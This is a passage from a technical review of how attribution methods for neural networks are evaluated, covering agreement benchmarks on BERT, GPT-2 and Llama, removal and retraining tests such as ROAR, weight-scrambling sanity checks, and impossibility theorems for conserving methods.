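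Kersten and colleagues suggest comparing CD with SHAP and integrated gradients instead. That would show whether the pattern is specific to CD, but not which method is right if they disagree.

A singular default is also plausible in transformers. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed ten training runs of a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters and one run of a larger model. After 256 and 512 training steps, the models always preferred singular verbs, whatever the subject. By step 2,000, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 97%. It's unclear whether the models still have the early default beneath the rule they learned later.

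### BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3

For transformers, Arras and colleagues built a harder version of the hit-rate test from 28,786 Wikipedia sentences. Every sentence has one to four attractors between the subject and the verb, all opposite in number to the subject, so choosing the last noun never works. BERT received the whole sentence with the verb masked, while GPT-2 and Llama 3 received only the words before the verb. The six models chose the right verb in 92% to 97% of cases.

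The attribution methods had to explain the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. Arras and colleagues scored them in four ways, using only sentences that the model got right:

- **Top two:** whether the subject is among the two highest-scoring tokens.
- **Reciprocal rank:** 1 if the subject ranks first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on.
- **Share of positive score:** how much of the total positive score falls on the subject.
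- **Per-token accuracy:** how many tokens have the expected sign, positive for the subject and zero or negative for everything else.

The first table shows how often the subject was among the top two tokens. LRP here means the version with frozen attention, and "gradient" means the gradient's magnitude.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
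| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 87% | 89% | 69% | 61% |
| LRP | 69% | 56% | 74% | 82% | 69% | 75% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 64% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Gradient | 78% | 56% | 59% | 58% | 28% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 21% | 26% | 32% | 37% | 38% |
| Random | 8% | 8% | 28% | 28% | 24% | 24% |

The second shows the subject's share of the positive score.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
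|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 34% | 40% | 29% | 27% |
| LRP | 21% | 19% | 37% | 41% | 22% | 24% |
| AttnLRP | 26% | 22% | 32% | 35% | 39% | 36% |
| Gradient | 25% | 18% | 26% | 27% | 15% | 14% |
| Gradient times input | 10% | 8% | 15% | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| Random | 4% | 4% | 15% | 15% | 13% | 13% |

The results for reciprocal rank were similar. The best values were 0.72 for the gradient on BERT base, 0.85 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 XL and 0.81 for AttnLRP on the smaller Llama.

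Per-token accuracy was not a useful measure. Random scores reached 0.50, gradient times input reached 0.50 to 0.61, and every other method did worse than random. Per-token accuracy counts any positive score outside the subject as an error, however small. The plain gradient is always positive, so it is wrong about every token except the subject.

No method is best on every model, and Arras and colleagues can't explain why the ranking changes between models with similar parts. In a few Llama examples, ALTI-Logit also gave a high score to the marker that opens the text, which would make it miss the subject more often. Gradient times input found the subject 73% of the time in Poerner and colleagues' LSTM but is close to random on GPT-2, which is consistent with its collapse at every normalization layer. A method's results on recurrent networks are thus a poor predictor of its results on transformers,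 and even its results on one transformer may not hold for another.

The answer key also needs checking. In an earlier benchmark, Ferrando and colleagues, who developed ALTI-Logit, treated the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even if it belonged to a different verb. They reported a reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small, while Arras and colleagues obtained 0.81 with the correct subjects.

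### When another word carries the evidence

Even a perfect answer key identifies only the word that should determine the verb's form, which may not be the word the model uses. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) points out that language models still struggle with agreement in complicated sentences, which may mean that they rely on specific patterns or surface clues instead of a general rule. A model that has learned such a clue can choose the right verb for the wrong reason, and a faithful attribution score will then highlight something other than the subject. BERT can also use clues that come after the verb, such as "their" in "The keys to the cabinet [mask] on their hooks", which suggests a plural.

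Pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject remove some of this doubt. If a model predicts "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", the subject must have caused the change. But the test is trivial for any method that uses the other sentence as its baseline, because the shared words automatically score zero and, by conservation, the subject receives the entire score. Such pairs are more informative about the network's internal parts, where the answer isn't obvious in advance.

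Yao and colleagues use them this way. Let G be the model's average preference for the first sentence's verb, as a difference in log probability. They measure a set of components C by two interventions on the first sentence:

sufficiency = (G_first − G_swapped) / (G_first − G_second)

necessity = (G_first − G_averaged) / G_first

Here "swapped" means that C has its activations from the second sentence, and "averaged" means that it has its average activations. Suppose G is 3 on the first sentence and −3 on the second. If swapping C lowers G from 3 to −1.5, C's sufficiency is 4.5/6 = 0.75. If averaging C lowers G from 3 to 0.6, C's necessity is 2.4/3 = 0.8.

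They used RelP scores to pick candidate neurons and these interventions to check them. In the final checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the agreement signal. Earlier in training, when accuracy was already high, two other heads carried it. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore need different explanations, even if they are checkpoints of the same model.

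Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran a similar check on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They computed RelP scores with attention weights and normalization held constant, then tested the selected neurons in the original model. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's agreement behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them removed nearly all of it, so scores computed with frozen attention can identify the neurons that matter for agreement. RelP beat integrated gradients in almost all settings and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

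### Texts with planted evidence

Another approach is to build the evidence into the text or the training data. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) uses training data that links actors' names in movie reviews to a positive or negative label, then compares how well integrated gradients, LIME and a new method based on attention heads detect the names. A planted clue proves only that the model could have used it, so the researcher also has to change the name and see whether the model's answer changes.

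*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses a test similar to the hybrid-document test. It joins passages from two collections, NarrativeQA and SciQ, into 2,000 paragraphs, each with a question whose answer lies in the second part. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the words needed to answer each question. The test can catch a method that highlights the irrelevant first part. But the marked words are the ones a reader would need, and a language model may be able to answer a science question without using the passage.

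*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses pairs of texts that differ by one known edit to test whether attribution to sparse features identifies the features that the edit changed. For inserted sentiment, a local version of SHAP ranked the changed features above others with an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. For removed sentiment, the AUC was only 0.52, possibly because a removed word leaves no active feature to score. Scores also correlated less with measured causal effects for removals (0.25) than for insertions (0.54).

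Training a model on an artificial language gives the most control, because the researcher writes its grammar. The bracket test by Jumelet and Zuidema worked this way, and Jumelet's dissertation, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), extends the approach to language models trained on artificial text that resembles natural language. A model with perfect accuracy on an artificial language has probably learned the intended rule, but a network can compute the same rule in several ways. The correct internal scores are fully known only if someone has also set the weights by hand, which Arras and colleagues suggest as a complement to their own test. Such networks are much simpler than GPT-2 or Llama, and the agreement results give little reason to expect a ranking of methods to hold in the larger models.

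## Testing scores by removing inputs and scrambling weights

Agreement tests work only when someone already knows which word should matter. Removal tests don't need this knowledge, so researchers can run them on any network and any data. They check whether removing the inputs with the highest scores affects the network's output the most.

### Deleting inputs in order of score

The usual test has four steps:

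1. Score every input and rank the inputs from highest to lowest.
2. Replace the highest-ranked input with a neutral value, such as a black pixel or a mask token, and run the network again.
3. Continue down the ranking, replacing one more input or small group each time.
4. Plot the output against the number of inputs removed and measure the area under the curve.

With a good ranking, the output falls early and the area is small. For images, this procedure is called pixel flipping. An insertion test instead restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a good ranking gives a large area. Ali and colleagues used this test with words.

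For text, most papers report two numbers. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the output as the highest-scoring words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the average drop when only the highest-scoring words remain, so lower is better. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with the model 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄. If all four inputs are 1, the output is 1 and the correct scores are the weights.

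| Inputs removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.75 (comprehensiveness) |
| Lowest score first | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 (sufficiency) |

The gap between the two averages, 0.25, is the area between the curves. For random rankings it averages zero.

The model 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ reaches 0.90 and 0.35 with equally correct scores, because it relies mostly on one input. These numbers therefore can't be compared across models. On short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the best comprehensiveness any ranking could achieve averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a result of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. They also found eleven published studies that make such comparisons.

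To fix this, they search for the removal orders that give the best and worst possible scores, then rescale each result relative to those two scores. Rescaling often changed which model scored best, but hardly changed how the attribution methods ranked within a model.

The search also shows a weakness of removal tests. By trying removals, an exhaustive search finds an order that does at least as well as any attribution method. A high result shows only that a method comes close to that order. The sizes of the scores don't affect the result, so scores of 400, 3, 2 and 1 do as well as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 if they rank the inputs in the same order.

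### Inputs the network has never seen

The main objection to removal tests is that a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out resembles nothing in the training data. The network may fail because the image is unfamiliar, whether or not the missing pixels were important.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect using ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the images, so the drop came mainly from their unfamiliar appearance.

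ROAR (remove and retrain) tests each attribution method by replacing the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, training a new network from scratch, and measuring its accuracy. It repeats this at several levels of removal, training five networks at each level.

Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters with a simulation in which only 4 of 16 inputs were informative. They deliberately ranked the other 12 highest. In the ordinary test, which doesn't retrain the model, accuracy fell quickly, so this bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 uninformative inputs were gone.

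In ROAR tests on real photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. (Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass.) Only some of the methods that combine scores from many noisy copies of an image clearly beat the random ranking.

The simpler methods may still have described the original network correctly, because ROAR tests a different, retrained network. Suppose the original recognizes a dog by its ears. If a correct attribution leads to the removal of the ears, the new network can learn to use the tail and remain accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide a loss of information, so they test many levels of removal, but this helps only once all the redundant parts are gone.

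ROAR also tends to give blurry heat maps better results. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished heat maps without using the network or the data. This couldn't add any information about the network, but it often improved the ROAR results. A likely reason is that a network can infer a single missing pixel from its neighbours but not a large missing patch. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly reports that smoothing a method's maps raised its result to the level of the best competitors.

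Another response is to keep the original network and fill the gaps with plausible content. ROAD, a variant of ROAR, estimates the missing pixels from their surroundings. *GANMEX* (2020) uses an image generator to produce realistic baselines from another class, and the sampling methods of Jin and colleagues use a language model to replace words. The altered inputs look more natural, but the filling may restore the information the test was supposed to remove. If "terrible" is deleted from "a terrible, boring film", a language model may well insert "dull", and the classifier's output will hardly change. Song and colleagues found that ROAD also favors blurry maps.

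The third response is to train on masked inputs. EVAL-X, which *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes as a variation of ROAR, trains one network on inputs with random parts hidden and uses it to evaluate every method. This takes much less compute than retraining for each method and removal level, but it again tests the scores on a different network from the one they explain.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids that problem by including training in its definition of faithfulness. Scores must predict the effects of removals, and removals count only if the explained model itself was trained on, or regularized for, the altered inputs. This is the cleanest solution, but it excludes most existing models. BERT only partly meets the condition because its original training hid a small share of the words, while a removal test eventually hides all of them.

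### AttnLRP on image and language transformers

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP without retraining the model. They removed inputs in both orders and reported the area between the two curves, which cancels some of the damage that any removal does. On the image transformer ViT-B-16, the average logit was 7.67 when they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first and 1.48 when they removed the highest-scoring first, so AttnLRP's result was 6.19.

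The tests used 3,200 ImageNet photographs for the image models and 4,000 texts for each language task. Llama 2 either classified IMDB reviews or predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles.

| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
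| Attention rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 2.60 | 2.86 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| SHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | – | – |
| Frozen-attention LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Frozen-attention LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 7.17 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP came first in every column, but its treatment of attention accounts for only part of its lead. On images, more than 90% of its lead over the original frozen-attention method comes from the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions in linear layers and works almost as well with frozen attention. On Llama 2, about half of the lead comes from the attention rules and the rest from the gated feed-forward blocks, where AttnLRP splits the score between gate and signal, while the frozen version assigns it all to the signal.

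The setup also favors LRP in two ways. Achtibat and colleagues chose the rules for image models by trying combinations on a removal test, although they also tuned several competing methods. They removed each word by setting its whole vector to zero, the same baseline that AttnLRP assumes when it splits a product equally. LRP's lead might be smaller with other replacements.

Frozen attention trails here, although it agreed better with leave-one-out on short reviews in the comparison by You and colleagues.

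### Comparing methods across architectures

The closest large comparison for convolutional networks is the ROAR study by Hooker and colleagues, and its results are quite different. Integrated gradients clearly beat a random baseline on both image transformers in the table, but not on ResNet-50 in ROAR. The architecture and the test both changed, so these results don't show which one is responsible. ROAR did not include LRP or contextual decomposition (CD).

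The ranking of methods varies even among transformers. In Ali and colleagues' insertion tests on text, gradient-weighted attention did worse than gradient times input. On Llama 2 it did far better, scoring 9.79 on Wikipedia while gradient times input scored 0.18.

Achtibat and colleagues also compared two language models on questions about a passage, checking how often the highest-scoring token was part of the answer. Flan-T5 uses standard attention and feed-forward layers, while Mixtral also has gated feed-forward blocks and a softmax that routes each token to a few of them.

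| Method | Flan-T5 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 94% | 96% |
| Frozen-attention LRP | 91% | 50% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 94% | 91% |
| Integrated gradients | 10% | 68% |

Frozen-attention LRP's performance drops sharply on Mixtral because of the model's extra products and router. When Achtibat and colleagues applied AttnLRP's rules to the attention layers alone, the figure rose from 50% to 70%. Applying them to the gated blocks as well raised it to 78%, and including the router raised it to 96%. A method that works on one transformer can therefore fail on another that adds a single operation the method doesn't handle.

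Edin and colleagues found more consistency among the classifiers they tested, which were based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. But even after rescaling, DecompX, the best method on longer Yelp reviews, had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one BERT model and only 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. All eight methods tested, which did not include CD, did poorly on that RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that the model combines words in ways that violate the methods' assumptions, though they didn't examine its internals.

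LRP has also done well outside text and photographs. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) studies a transformer for brain recordings, where LRP scores for individual samples reached 0.804 on a removal test, about 15 times the result for a random order. The benefit varied greatly from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of 0.860.

### Results on newer language models

The Llama 2 and ResNet-50 results come from models that are long outdated. Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 use newer models and support LRP in general, but they don't clearly show which version of it is best.

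*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines 60 cases in which language models failed at tasks such as programming, mathematics and following instructions. Altering inputs in order of their scores fixed the failure in every case with both AttnLRP and frozen-attention LRP, but not always with the plain gradient. The two LRP versions differed only marginally, and the paper concludes that either would do for this purpose.

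Some new results show only that attribution beats guessing. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), ranking by score beat random orders on 91% of targets in deletion tests and 78% in insertion tests. The weaker insertion result matters because a method can find words the model needs without finding a set that is enough by itself.

The choice of test can also affect how well a method appears to perform. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes a method that came second on Llama and third on Mistral in deletion tests but did slightly worse in insertion tests. The paper attributes this to the method's dense heat maps, in which many words have similar scores and a little noise can change their order.

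When a language model writes out its reasoning, a word in the question may affect the answer only through an intermediate step that the model wrote. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces scores back through these steps instead of linking each generated word directly to the prompt. Its graphs connect words, unlike the feature graphs described earlier. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion parameters, tracing the steps improved the result in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average gain was 16%. The gain appeared with all five underlying attribution methods, so for these models, including the intermediate steps may matter more than picking the best method.

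Removing inputs is also less informative for large models, because they can often answer from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that deleting the selected sentences from a prompt had a limited effect with every method, since the model could still write plausible text without them. A small effect could therefore mean that the sentence was irrelevant, or that the model used it when it was present and relied on memory when it was removed.

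The newer studies are often small or hard to compare. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) covers six models but only seven prompts. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to compare models before and after removing attention layers, a comparison that calls for Edin and colleagues' rescaling. The two metric names also vary in meaning. In the sentence-level study, good explanations have high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness, the reverse of the usual convention.

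### Scrambling the weights

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the input. If a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomized the weights of image networks layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the heat maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorize their training images.

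| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | passes |
| GradCAM | passes |
| Guided backpropagation | fails |
| Guided GradCAM | fails |
| Gradient times input | mixed |
| Integrated gradients | mixed |

GradCAM builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, and guided GradCAM multiplies this map by the output of guided backpropagation. The maps from guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM barely changed, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without using a trained network.

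The results are mixed and depend on whether the signs of the scores are considered. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signed scores became uncorrelated with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the outline of a bird remained visible in the heat maps, because both methods multiply by the input, which still contained the bird. People who judge heat maps by eye could easily miss that the network no longer worked.

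Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP separately, but its basic rule equals gradient times input in ReLU networks, so the mixed result applies to it there too. LRP's positive rule seems more likely to fail because, like guided backpropagation, it discards negative contributions. The study did not test CD either. CD uses every layer's weights to compute its scores, so randomizing the output layer would change them, but it is unclear how much the heat maps would change.

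*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. The main object in an ordinary photograph often has the strongest outlines, so trained and random networks may highlight the same area for different reasons. The paper instead combines two objects in one image, such as a digit and a shape, and trains a network to classify only one of them. On these images, guided backpropagation passed the revised check because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and produced a visibly different map for a random one. The plain gradient also passed.

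The original failures are still a reason to be cautious about guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs, but they don't prove that its scores are independent of the network in every setting. Passing the scrambling test is also weak evidence, since a method that returned new random numbers each time would pass.

### A theorem about conserving methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some scores can't reliably answer a simple question: if this input increased slightly, would the output rise or fall? The theorem covers every method with two properties:

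- **Completeness:** the scores sum to the output minus the baseline output (conservation).
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score is what it would be if its function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, LIME or SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), because they are not complete.

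The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary within some range around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside that range. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with linear pieces farther away. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Two functions of a single input show why the scores fail:

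f(x) = max(0, x)

g(x) = 1.5·max(0, x) − 2.5·max(0, x − 0.8)

The functions f and g are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, but at x = 1, f is rising and g is falling. With a baseline of zero, completeness forces a score of 1 for both functions, so we can't tell from the score which one the network computes. The proof constructs such pairs for any two local behaviours.

Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between "rising" and "falling". Let p be the probability of a correct answer for the least favourable rising model, and q the same probability for the least favourable falling model. By the theorem, p + q ≤ 1, a bound that a coin flip already reaches.

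This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases. On tables of data, such as credit applications, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing, though these tests changed one pixel at a time, which rarely changes an image network's output much.

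Neither CD nor LRP has the two properties in general, because CD's scores for single inputs leave out interactions and LRP loses part of the score to biases. Both methods can still be tested on the same pair of functions by building each function as a small ReLU network and calculating the scores from the published rules.

| At x = 1 | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a small increase in x | rises | falls |
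| Drop in output if x is set to zero | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients and SHAP, zero baseline | 1 | 1 |
| CD, convolutional rules | 1 | 1 |
| LRP, positive rule below the output | 1 | 1 |
| LRP, basic rule | 1 | −1 |

CD and the positive rule fail in the same way as integrated gradients, although the theorem doesn't formally cover them. The basic rule succeeds because it equals gradient times input here. For g, the remaining score of 2 goes to the bias.

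But the basic rule's −1 would be wrong in a removal test, because setting x to zero lowers the output by 1. The methods that fail on small changes predict this drop exactly. The theorem is therefore no reason to reject integrated gradients or CD for questions about removal, though a good removal result doesn't show that they are reliable for small changes.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Two equally accurate models may rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them. This is more of a problem for finding out which inputs matter in general than for explaining one fixed network.

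For a narrow question about one network, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network on many altered inputs instead of interpreting scores. In one example, a user tests whether a model is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs detect a sensitivity of the chosen size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.
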